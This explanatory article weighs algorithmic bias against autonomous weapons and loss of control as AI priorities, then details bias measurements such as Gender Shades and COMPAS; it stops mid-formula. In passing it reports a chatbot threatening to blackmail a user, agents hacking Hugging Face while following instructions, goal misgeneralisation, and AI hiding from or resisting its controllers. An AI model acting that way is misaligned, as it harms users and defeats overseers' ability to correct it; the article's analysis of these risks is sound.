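# Algorithmic bias or killer robots: the debate over which AI harms deserve priority

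## What is being compared when bias is called the nearer danger?

People who build, study or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which of its harms should take priority. Some put discrimination first, as when software that helps decide who gets credit, a job or parole treats some groups worse than others. Others worry more about weapons that choose their own targets, or about future machines that nobody could stop. John Giannandrea, then Google's head of search and AI, made an early and much-repeated contribution to this debate when he called biased data "the real safety question" in an interview for MIT Technology Review's *Forget Killer Robots*, published in October 2017.

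### What Giannandrea said and what the article added

He argued that machine-learning systems pick up patterns from examples, so "if we give these systems biased data, they will be biased." He wanted developers to be open about their training data and to look for hidden biases in it. He also said he would not trust a "black box" sold to support medical decisions, meaning a product whose buyer doesn't know how it works or what data went into it.

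He was impatient with talk of superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability. He objected to the assumption that a system that makes people obsolete would arrive suddenly. He said he understood the concern, but that it had gotten "way too much airtime", and he saw "no technological basis" for thinking such a system was imminent.

Giannandrea had said much the same at TechCrunch Disrupt, a technology conference in San Francisco, on September 19. Huddleston (2017), in *Google’s AI Chief Is ‘Definitely Not Worried About the AI Apocalypse’*, quotes him describing the leap to superhuman intelligence as "unwarranted and borderline irresponsible", and AI systems as "not nearly as general purpose as a 4-year-old child". Peters (2018), in *Meet Apple’s new SVP for ML and AI (video)*, transcribed more of that appearance after Giannandrea had moved to Apple. In it, he complained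 of people "unreasonably concerned about the imminent arrival of artificial general intelligence", meaning AI with the breadth of human intelligence. He objects each time to timing and hype, and does not argue in these remarks that a superintelligent machine would be safe.

The comparison with killer robots is the reporter's. After mentioning algorithms that may distort medical care or criminal justice (the main example is COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' likelihood of reoffending), the reporter comments, "This is surely a lot more important than killer robots, at least for now." The headline omits "at least for now". A second headline, preserved in a link on a blog at CSUN, a Californian university, attributes the phrase to Giannandrea: "Google's AI chief says forget Elon Musk's killer robots". Nothing in his quoted words matches it. He did rank the dangers to a degree, since calling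 biased data the *real* safety question implies that superintelligence is a lesser one, but he ranked only those two.

### Two meanings of "killer robots"

In August 2017, some weeks before the interview, founders and heads of AI and robotics companies wrote to the United Nations about autonomous weapons. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human approval; Article 36's *We do not have long to act* defines them in almost the same way. *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban on Killer Robots* (Conn, 2017) notes that people often call them killer robots, and Human Rights Watch (2017) treats the two terms as synonyms. The letter warned of a "third revolution in warfare". Fortune (2017) pointed out that the demand for an international ban appeared in the accompanying press release, while the letter itself was "more circumspect".

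The signatories included Elon Musk, the founder of SpaceX, and Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, Google's own AI laboratory. Google's AI chief says nothing about weapons in the interview, or in the lines that Huddleston and Peters quote. If "killer robots" means autonomous weapons, the headlines wrongly imply that he dismissed a danger that two leaders of a Google laboratory had just asked the United Nations to act on.

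"Killer robots" can also mean machines that outthink people and turn against them. The line under the headline in MIT Technology Review uses this sense when it refers to "super-intelligent killer robots". An autonomous weapon serves one side in a conflict and needs only enough intelligence to find a target, so the worry is about the people who build and launch it. The worry about a hostile superintelligence is that it would serve nobody and its makers could not restrain it. A treaty among states might deal with autonomous weapons, but it would do less about a machine that its own developers had misunderstood.

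Musk probably helped to blur the two meanings. He signed the letter on weapons, and the article also cites his warnings that AI is a bigger threat than North Korea and could cause a third world war. Some writers of the time did separate the meanings. Allee Manning, covering the San Francisco talk for the news site Inverse, mentioned proposals to ban killer robots separately from AI that "wrests itself from human control", though the article grouped both as doomsday predictions. An essay by Rahtz in a newsletter of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, also treated long-term AI risk and autonomous weapons as distinct concerns. Rahtz did not think research on long-term risk was the pressing need at the time, but was alarmed by autonomous weapons after looking into them "only for the sake of completeness". A reader can easily think autonomous weapons are urgent and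 runaway AI is remote, and so can't simply agree or disagree with a headline that says to forget killer robots.

### The dangers defined

*Algorithmic bias* is systematic error or unequal treatment by an automated system that disadvantages a group of people. At a conference that Google dates to September 26, 2017, Giannandrea described asking people around the world to sketch a chair and finding that different cultures draw different stick figures, according to the notes in Joho the Blog's *[liveblog] Google AI Conference*. If a company trained a drawing-recognition program on sketches from only one country, the program would make more mistakes for users elsewhere, even though nobody had meant to slight them. This would be a nuisance with chairs, but the same skew in software that screens job applicants would deny some people jobs.

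*Misalignment* is an AI system's pursuit of goals that its developers or users did not intend. Joho the Blog describes a mild case, though the blogger warns that he may not have recorded it accurately. YouTube's recommendation model at first looked only at how many people watched a video, and gave better results once it also considered how much people used the service over time. The number of viewers is a stand-in for what the company wants, and a system that maximises it can score well while serving people badly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this goal misspecification. It also describes goal misgeneralisation, which likewise involves no malice and occurs when a system draws the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored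 it and went to the old spot.

*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. It resembles a skidding car, which no longer goes where the driver steers it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), who surveyed how different industries use the term, found a sense close to this in road safety. Unlike a skidding car, an AI system might also hide from the people controlling it and resist their attempts to stop it. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This would require a system that can undermine human control, tends to use that ability harmfully, and operates in a setting that gives it the opportunity. Misalignment alone falls well short of this. Bengio and colleagues mention a misaligned chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and ruin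 him or her, but people could still correct it or take it offline.

How near loss of control seems depends partly on how it is defined. In their survey, Stix and colleagues found no agreed definition. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes, among other things, a system that behaves contrary to its operators' instructions, which, read loosely, would cover ordinary malfunctions. Other definitions require that there be no clear way to regain control. Stix and colleagues therefore grade events by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). "Deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and can be contained only with difficulty. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction. People who say that loss of control has already happened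 may mean deviation, while those who call it science fiction may mean strict loss of control.

*Catastrophic risk* is the chance of harm on the scale of a society or more, such as a whole country's power grid staying down for a winter. *Existential risk* is the part of catastrophic risk that threatens human extinction or permanent collapse. Both terms describe the size of a harm, whatever its cause. Conn reports that the AI researcher Stuart Russell, commenting on the 2017 letter, described swarms of lethal microdrones as "new weapons of mass destruction". If he is right, autonomous weapons could cause a catastrophe without superintelligence.

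### Near in what sense?

Researchers often sort these concerns into "near-term" and "long-term" issues. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that the two labels conflate several questions. One guide to careers in AI policy, for instance, defined near-term issues as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues as those that arise only, or to a much greater extent, when AI is much more advanced. A harm that exists now and will grow as AI advances fits both definitions.

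"Beyond Near- and Long-Term" replaces the labels "near-term" and "long-term" with four dimensions. *Capabilities* is whether the issue comes from present AI systems or from much more advanced ones. *Impacts* is when the effects on society occur, now or far in the future. *Certainty* is how well people understand the issue and how much of it is speculation. *Extremity* is the scale of the harm, and whether a researcher gives priority to the largest harms. Capabilities and impacts are both about time, while the paper suggests that certainty and extremity are better understood as motives for choosing one topic over another. All four are matters of degree, and they are not independent, since anyone who wants to work on the largest harms may have to accept more speculation.

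Prunkl and Whittlestone chart issues on capabilities and impacts alone. Carrying the exercise through all four dimensions gives roughly this picture:

| Danger | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic bias | Present systems | Immediate, and possibly long-lasting | High that it occurs; people measure it in different ways | From nuisance to lost work or liberty, across whole groups |
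| Autonomous weapons | Present or soon-expected systems | Immediate once in use; an arms race could last much longer | The mechanism is clear, the effect on war less so | From a single wrongful killing to mass killing by swarms |
| Loss of control | More advanced than the systems of early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues | Unknown date; possibly permanent | Low; experts disagree sharply | From costly but containable damage to extinction |

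Autonomous weapons are much closer to bias in time than a reader of the 2017 headline would expect. Prunkl and Whittlestone list them as a near-term issue, alongside algorithmic bias, data privacy and accidents with self-driving cars. Ryan Gariepy, a robotics founder who signed the 2017 letter, had already called such weapons "on the cusp of development right now". By this classification, both bias and autonomous weapons are near-term dangers, so nearness cannot determine which deserves priority.

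Bias is nearer than loss of control, at least on capabilities and certainty. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, though not at levels that would enable loss of control. That finding may soon be out of date, since by their own account the length of task that AI agents can carry out unaided had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The contrast is weaker on impacts. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices that present algorithms perpetuate could have "very long-lasting and irreversible consequences for inequality", in which case a present technology would also cause harm far into the future.

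A nearer danger doesn't necessarily deserve priority. Prunkl and Whittlestone illustrate this with a dispute from 2016. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni used a survey of experts, few of whom expected superhuman AI soon, to argue against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that such AI could threaten humanity's existence. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never depended on superintelligence being imminent. A distant danger can deserve attention now if it is large enough and preparing for it is slow. Similarly, Giannandrea's remark about the missing "technological basis" was reasonable for the AI of 2017 and bears on how long people have to prepare, but it doesn't settle whether they should begin.

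Concluding that bias should come first because it is nearer requires a further premise. Prunkl and Whittlestone list several that people hold, often without stating them. One is the moral view that we owe more to people alive today than to future people, or more to those who are worst off. Another is a forecast that AI will advance slowly enough for society to solve present problems before it meets the next ones. A third is doubt that anyone can do useful work on a danger that does not exist yet. Giannandrea relies on the forecast in his interview. Someone who rejects it could still put bias first on moral grounds, and new evidence about the speed of AI progress would do little to change their mind.

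Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, object to the labels "near-term" and "long-term". They argue that "near-term" is inaccurate for bias, inequality and discrimination, because these will persist for the foreseeable future. They add that the label can belittle, since it may suggest that people who give such issues priority are short-sighted. They also consider "long-term" inaccurate, because failures to make AI do what people want may cause significant harm within a decade, if they have not done so already, and they say the label can flatter its users as farsighted. The point about accuracy is hard to dispute, and it agrees with what Prunkl and Whittlestone say about lasting injustice. Bristow and colleagues offer the point about belittling as a possibility, without evidence of how often listeners hear the label that way.

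Even without the two labels, people would still sort the dangers, because institutions need some way to divide the work. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and leaves bias, which the 2025 edition covered, to other assessments. Bengio and colleagues present this as a division of labour and don't judge which harms are worse. Still, readers who find no treatment of bias in a report on "safety" could wrongly conclude that bias is not a safety issue. Bristow and colleagues make a related complaint that reserving the word "safety" for extinction risk implies that biased law enforcement is not a safety issue for the people subjected to it. In 2017, Giannandrea called bias the real safety question, though he hedged by adding "if you want to call it that".

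## Which industry leaders have put present harms first, and on what grounds?

Others in the industry also dismissed hostile superintelligence, but not all of them shared Giannandrea's focus on bias. Andrew Ng has worried more about lost jobs, and Yann LeCun about a few companies controlling AI. Their reasons also differ. Some thought it was too early to do useful work on the problem, and some deny that the technology leads to such a machine at all. Others point to the people AI systems already harm, an argument that would still hold if superintelligence arrived next year.

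### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng helped start Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group, and by 2015 he was chief scientist of Baidu, the Chinese search company. In an interview that February, available as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People may settle Mars and one day die of its pollution, he said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". Asked to look 40 years ahead, Ng gave no date but said human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, since translation programs had processed far more text than any person could read and still translated worse than people. He said jobs were the bigger worry.

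Ng had a shorter version by March 2016, when Fortune (2016) quoted him as saying, "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." Here "killer robots" means hostile superintelligent machines. He makes the same comparison, using the phrase "AI evil superintelligence", in a Quora answer that HuffPost republished as *Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*.

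Ng's comparison of evil AI to overpopulation on Mars combines a forecast that it might be hundreds or even thousands of years away with a claim about tractability, that nobody could do productive work on it yet. The second claim could be true if the danger is 300 years away but false if it is 30 years away. The comparison may also make the problem look easier than it is. Settlers on Mars would see their towns fill up over generations and could respond, whereas people who worry about superintelligence fear they would notice the danger too late.

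Oren Etzioni, of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, relied on expert opinion. The blog post *The fearless side of the great debate* (2017) lists his MIT Technology Review article of September 20, 2016, "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He had asked AI researchers when superintelligence would arrive and received 80 answers, a response rate of 41%, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

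Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell answered Etzioni in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They repeated that Bostrom had never relied on superintelligence being imminent, and they criticised Etzioni's survey. Etzioni had not asked respondents about danger, but he took an answer of "more than 25 years" to mean that they saw no threat. Russell had given that answer himself, and he did see a threat. They noted that the same figures would support the headline that 75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. They also compared Etzioni with Lord Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction.

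Dafoe and Russell were right about the survey, since a question about dates can't show whether experts see a danger. But they also report that more than half of the researchers in Bostrom's survey gave at least a 15 percent chance that the effect of human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or an existential catastrophe. This figure combines two very different outcomes, so it does not mean that half of them feared extinction. The Rutherford story shows that eminent scientists can be badly wrong about timing, but it is little evidence of how often they are.

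Two years before this dispute, the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) made the case for early work. It predicted human-level machines later than most AI scientists did, but argued that research should begin anyway because a good outcome would take several decades of research and coordination. That is a reason to start early only if somebody can tell what work would help, so tractability is the central question.

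In his published response of November 2, 2016, Etzioni did not address the point about imminence. He said that claims about AI risk should rest on data, apologised for having quoted an insult to Bostrom, and left time to settle the rest. He later proposed warning signs that human-level AI is near. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists them, including fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and programs that formulate their own learning problems. He thought it would be too late by the time a machine passed a full Turing test, in which it must pass for a human in conversation. Here he concedes a real point to Dafoe and Russell, that people could wait too long.

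### No path from today's systems

Ng's second argument in 2015 was that he saw no path "for the software we write to turn evil". He developed it in December 2023 in the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. He wrote that most arguments that AI could cause human extinction amount to "it could happen", which nobody can disprove. He proposed instead to list the steps a catastrophe requires, estimate the probability of each, and multiply the probabilities.

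Ng calculated the chance of an AI takeover that ends in human extinction within a century by multiplying the probabilities of three steps. First, one of the world's top AI systems adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity (less than 0.1%). Second, other leading systems fail to identify it and raise the alarm or stop it (less than 1%). Third, it gains the means to kill everyone (less than 1%). These upper limits multiply to one in ten million. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and some of his assumptions debatable, but he believed the risk was "vanishingly small".

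The method is useful because it lets critics say exactly where they disagree. Multiplying the figures is valid only if the second and third are probabilities *given that* the earlier steps have happened, and those may be much higher than the probability of each step on its own. For example, if developers' training methods leave a system with a dangerous goal, rival systems trained by similar methods may be poor guards against it. Errors also compound, so if each of Ng's figures is ten times too low, the answer rises a thousandfold, to one in ten thousand. He also estimates the risk from only one route to extinction, while the total risk is the sum over all routes.

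Others think the risk is much higher. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, has estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, says the median estimate in a survey of AI researchers is about 10 percent. That is a million times Ng's figure. Neither number can be calculated from past cases, so they are best read as summaries of what each person finds plausible.

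LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and was Meta's chief AI scientist before founding AMI Labs. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The interview was published on October 1, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. LeCun said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed poor oversight and "leaky" test environments.

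This is a reply to people who imagine a machine with a will of its own, but not to Dafoe and Russell, who had explicitly set aside "spontaneous malevolent consciousness" and argued that the risk comes from misspecified goals. An agent that breaks into a company while doing what its instructions literally require is a small example of that risk. LeCun's stronger point is that better engineering would have prevented the break-in. He and Hinton disagree about whether it would also contain much more capable systems.

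The entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan thinks highly of present AI but rejects the extinction scenario. He has argued that AI may already have reached something like general intelligence, as the interviewer notes in Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*. Yet he puts extinction by AI in the same category as an alien landing, and calls it a "made-up risk" that people know from films. Films may have made the idea familiar, but they aren't evidence about what AI can do. Kaplan counts biological warfare and possibly nuclear war as real existential risks.

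### Harm to people now

Richard Socher, who later founded the search company You.com, came closest to Giannandrea's position. In *AI isn't dangerous, but human bias is*, which the World Economic Forum published in 2019, he called a rogue superintelligence "science fiction" and discussed bias in lending instead. If a bank has made few loans to women or minorities, a program trained on its records may rate such applicants as bad risks. The bank can delete race and gender from the data, but postcodes may still reveal race. Socher proposed that more diverse teams find such traces and "curate bias out" of the data.

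Executives at other companies have argued that attention should go first to present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects several such statements. At the 2023 AI Safety Summit, Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, contrasted "doomsday scenarios" with "immediate" and "tangible" risks. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said in 2024 that the current problems with AI deserved full attention, and was sceptical of futuristic predictions about AI's capabilities.

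Some fierce critics of the technology companies use similar words. Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher, told a digital-rights conference in June 2023 that talk of existential risk was a diversion by the same people who were investing heavily in AI. Swoboda and colleagues also cite Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch, who wanted attention on known problems such as misinformation, biased training data and lost privacy. Gebru and Clegg can agree that present harms come first but disagree about who is responsible for them. Clegg was speaking for one of the largest companies in the field, and Gebru's complaint is about such companies.

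Joy Buolamwini, another critic, is hard to place in any division between bias and killer robots. Swoboda and colleagues fault her book *Unmasking AI* (2023) for moving between lethal weapons systems, individual deaths and structural violence (harm caused by social arrangements without any single attacker) without clearly separating them. She may have had a reason to keep them together, since a person can die from a weapon or from being wrongly refused treatment, and neither death requires a superintelligence. But comparing the sizes of these dangers requires separating them.

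In his Senate statement, Ng applies this priority to policy by arguing for regulation of AI's applications rather than the underlying technology. He compares AI to the electric motor. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either can go into a dangerous medical device or an armed drone, so he thinks it makes sense to regulate the devices and weapons. He wants underwriting software "to be fair, and not discriminate based on protected characteristics", and objects to rules that apply to AI models because of their size. He would ask more of companies as their reach grows, because a chatbot with 100 million users can do more harm than one with 100. The analogy works well for lending but less well for loss of control, because a motor has no goals to carry from one product to another, while a misaligned model might bring its faults into every product that uses it.

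### The leaders who rank catastrophe first or equal

Other company heads were already warning of catastrophe when Ng first mentioned Mars. Demis Hassabis had made an AI ethics board a condition of selling DeepMind to Google. Elon Musk called AI "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization", as quoted in KUOW's *Here's a more optimistic view*. Mark Zuckerberg publicly disagreed with Musk in 2017, and *The fearless side of the great debate* also lists the inventor Ray Kurzweil among those who found the fears unfounded.

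Many more joined them in 2023. In March, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a pause in giant AI experiments. In May, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* gives the wording of both. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI and a former student of Ng's, signed the May statement. It does not mention discrimination, and a person could sign it and still think biased lending deserved equal effort.

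Hinton left Google that same month. Swoboda and colleagues report that he left because he worried about the potentially devastating effects of its AI systems and wanted to criticise the company freely.

### The exchange of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and accused his former employers of gambling with people's lives. His post reached 150 million views, according to *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Altman then called for stronger safeguards and slower development of the most capable models. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent.

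Zuckerberg disagreed, and Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings 'More Science Fiction Than Science'* reports his view that competition and liability already give AI companies enough reason to build safe systems, without a coordinated slowdown. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "safety is an engineering problem, not a legal one" and that companies can pause when a system isn't safe. Liability deters some of these dangers better than others. A rejected borrower can sue a bank, and the prospect of paying damages may make the bank more careful. But nobody could collect damages for an extinction, so a company that risked one would never have to pay in proportion to the harm.

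Ng told Bloomberg TV on September 17 that the warnings were "much more science fiction than science" and asked for work on practical engineering problems and better testing. He had reached nearly the same conclusion in 2015 for different reasons, when he allowed that some AI might turn evil in hundreds of years. In October 2026 he called it "a ridiculous statement for any business to make" that its product could wipe out humanity, "because technology just doesn't work that way", as NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026) reports. He compared AI to aviation, where engineers made aircraft safe by repeatedly finding and fixing faults. But those engineers could learn from crashes because each one killed a limited number of people, and anyone who worries about an irreversible AI accident will doubt that AI developers would get the same chance.

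According to TVW, LeCun thought the biggest danger was "capture and centralized control of AI," rather than bias, because he expected people to get nearly everything they read through AI systems.

Meta's leaders no longer agree with one another. By late November 2026 its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, had warned that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people might lose control of AI systems that improve themselves. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that a good outcome probably required the whole industry to leave its "default path". This is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's confidence in existing incentives. In three years, Meta has had a policy chief who wanted attention on present problems, a chief scientist who found the fear of extinction baseless, and an AI chief who partly shares that fear.

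European legislators avoided choosing which harms to put first. Constantin points out that a single paragraph of the EU's AI Act lists cyberattacks and disinformation together with loss of control, a danger Ng dismisses. Listing several dangers in a law is easy, but regulators still have to decide which to investigate first.

### Who gains from each warning?

Each side accuses the other of self-interest. A company that sells AI services has reason to want bias treated as the main danger, as long as bias is a fault in the data, because customers can then buy a better version of the same product and nobody needs to stop building larger models. The claim in Socher's essay that "AI bias isn't the result of the technology being flawed" fits this pattern, as does Giannandrea's advice to look for hidden biases in training data.

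The suspicion has limits. Socher's own example of postcodes undermined the easy remedy. Ng asked the Senate for rules that would cost large companies money, including a duty to give researchers and regulators data about the biggest platforms. But he has interests as well. AI Fund, the investment firm he founded, posted his statement on its website. The firm backs AI start-ups, so it would benefit from the light treatment of small companies and free models that he recommends. His list of people with "incentives to create hype" includes large companies, non-profits and individuals who earn speaking fees, but leaves out anyone who gains from playing the danger down.

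Critics of catastrophe warnings, in turn, say the warnings make AI products look more powerful and keep out competitors. Ng told the senators that large companies wanted licensing rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. In 2026 he added that claiming a technology could end the world helps convince investors that it is powerful. The investor Steve Eisman said that AI companies had no lasting advantage over their rivals and were "trying to manufacture a crisis that will create regulation". Writing from the left, Marx urged readers of *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* not to treat the industry as a trustworthy narrator. Rivals say similar things about Anthropic. Mint's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun rejects Anthropic's 50 percent job loss prediction* quotes a leaked memo in which an OpenAI executive described Anthropic's message as "built on fear".

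Several facts don't fit this charge well. SiliconANGLE's *Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction is overblown* (2023) reports that when Ng made the charge in October 2023, Hinton replied that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. Coxon also resigned. According to The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026), OpenAI withheld its latest model over safety concerns in autumn 2026, and Anthropic conceded in a regulatory filing that its products may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Withholding a model costs a company sales, but the filing is weaker evidence because companies also disclose risks to protect themselves from lawsuits.

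The critics also disagree about the motive for the warnings. Ng calls them "great PR", while LeCun calls them "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". LeCun also describes Amodei as "completely deluded", which implies that Amodei means what he says. Amodei's policies have puzzled people on the other side. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* objects that he expected powerful AI within one or two years and yet proposed to begin with transparency rules. California's SB 53, a fairly light law of that kind, did not pass until almost three years after the launch of ChatGPT. Someone trying to shut out competitors or someone who took a two-year forecast literally would presumably want stricter rules. His call in September for a slower pace was closer to his warnings.

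Swoboda and colleagues tested one part of the charge, that talk of existential risk increases investment. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that the warnings had caused this. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it could have both attracted the money and prompted the worry. They add that many signatories of the 2023 statement were academics and others without an executive's financial interest. Risto Uuk, a co-author, has an interest of his own, since he works for the Future of Life Institute, which issued the letter calling for a pause.

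Even if every accusation of self-interest were correct, a motive can only make a person's statement worthless as evidence, not turn it into evidence for the opposite. In probability theory, how far a statement should change a listener's mind depends on how much more likely the speaker is to make it if it is true than if it is false. If Amodei would warn of catastrophe in either case, because warnings help Anthropic, his warnings should leave the listener's estimate of the risk unchanged. The same holds for a cloud company that would blame the data whatever the facts. Sincerity also does little to settle the matter. Hinton gave up a job at Google to say that AI might end humanity, and LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with him for the same line of research, thinks he is wrong.

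## What harm does biased AI do now, and how well is it measured?

Gomez, Clegg and Gebru all appeal to harms that people already suffer. The strength of that appeal depends on how large those harms are and whether AI adds to them or only repeats what people were doing before. Researchers can explain how software comes to treat groups unequally, and they have measured this unequal treatment in several systems, but they know far less about how many people it has harmed.

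### How bias gets in

To build a system that predicts something, developers collect examples, label each one with the answer the system should learn to give, and train the system to reproduce those labels. People then act on the predictions, and records of their actions may become examples for the next version. Bias can enter at any of these steps.

The examples an AI system learns from may leave some people out. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested Microsoft, IBM and Face++ programs that classify a person's gender from a photograph. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted by skin tone. No program misclassified more than 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men, but the worst misclassified 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women. Developers could easily miss these errors because lighter-skinned faces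 made up about 80 and 86 percent of two standard collections of test photographs. A shortage of darker faces in the companies' training data is probably the cause, but Buolamwini and Gebru couldn't inspect that data to prove it. The companies could fix the fault. When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8 percent to 1.5 percent.

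Collecting more examples does not correct bias when the labels record past discrimination. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had trained an experimental recruiting program on ten years of applications, most of them from men. The program learned to mark down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a women's club. More records like these would have produced the same result. Engineers removed that fault but could not be sure the program would not discriminate in other ways, and Amazon abandoned the project. The company said its recruiters had never used the program to evaluate candidates, in which case it harmed no applicants.

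Bias can also arise when a label is accurate but measures the wrong thing. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues examined a commercial program that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future medical costs as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Among about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at one large hospital, the program predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so Black patients had to be sicker to reach the same score. At the score that brought automatic enrolment, they had 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Ranking patients by illness would have raised the Black share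 of those above that score from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Deleting race from the data would have changed nothing, because the program did not use it. When the researchers worked with the developer on a label that combined cost with health, the bias fell by 84 percent.

Finally, a system's own decisions can shape the data it later learns from. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a predictive-policing program on records of drug crime in Oakland, California. Surveys suggested that drug use was similar across racial groups, but police had recorded most drug crime in a few, largely non-white neighbourhoods. The program would have directed patrols at Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. When the researchers assumed that extra patrols would find extra crime, the program predicted even more crime in the same neighbourhoods. This was a simulation,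 so it shows how such a loop works, but not how often one has happened.

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and often demanded years of benefits back over a small paperwork mistake. From 2013 it used a risk-scoring program to choose which benefit claims its staff should check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the program treated the lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor, and that the officials who reviewed high-scoring claims received no explanation of the score. The government resigned in January 2021, and the state promised victims at least €30,000 each.

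Nobody disputes those injuries, but it is hard to tell how much the software contributed to them. It selected families for checks, and under a harsh reading of the law, a missing signature could then leave a family with a ruinous debt. Investigators also found many of the families without the program, by targeting particular childminding agencies. Correcting only the risk score would have spread the harsh treatment more evenly among nationalities without making it any milder.

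### COMPAS and the arithmetic of fairness

COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' likelihood of reoffending, became the best-known case of algorithmic bias in 2016. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, matched the 2013 and 2014 scores of people in Broward County, Florida, with later court and jail records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and a score of 5 or more out of 10 as "higher risk". The main comparison covered 7,214 defendants.

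Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants had received a higher-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, 48 percent of white defendants and 28 percent of Black defendants had received a low score. ProPublica's reporters concluded that the program was biased against Black people.

Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, rejected this conclusion "unequivocally" in its *Response to ProPublica*. It argued that defendants with a higher-risk score should be equally likely to reoffend whatever their race, and COMPAS did fairly well on that test. Among defendants with a higher-risk score, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants reoffended, according to ProPublica's own tables.

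Both sides had their numbers right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that a program generally can't satisfy both ideas of fairness when one group reoffends more often than the other. Four quantities are involved:

- The *base rate*, p, is the share of a group that reoffends.
- The *precision*, PPV, is the share of people with a high-risk label who do reoffend.
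- The *miss rate*, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the program labels low risk.
- The *false positive rate*, FPR, is the share of people who don't reoffend but still get a high-risk label.

Any three of them fix the fourth:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

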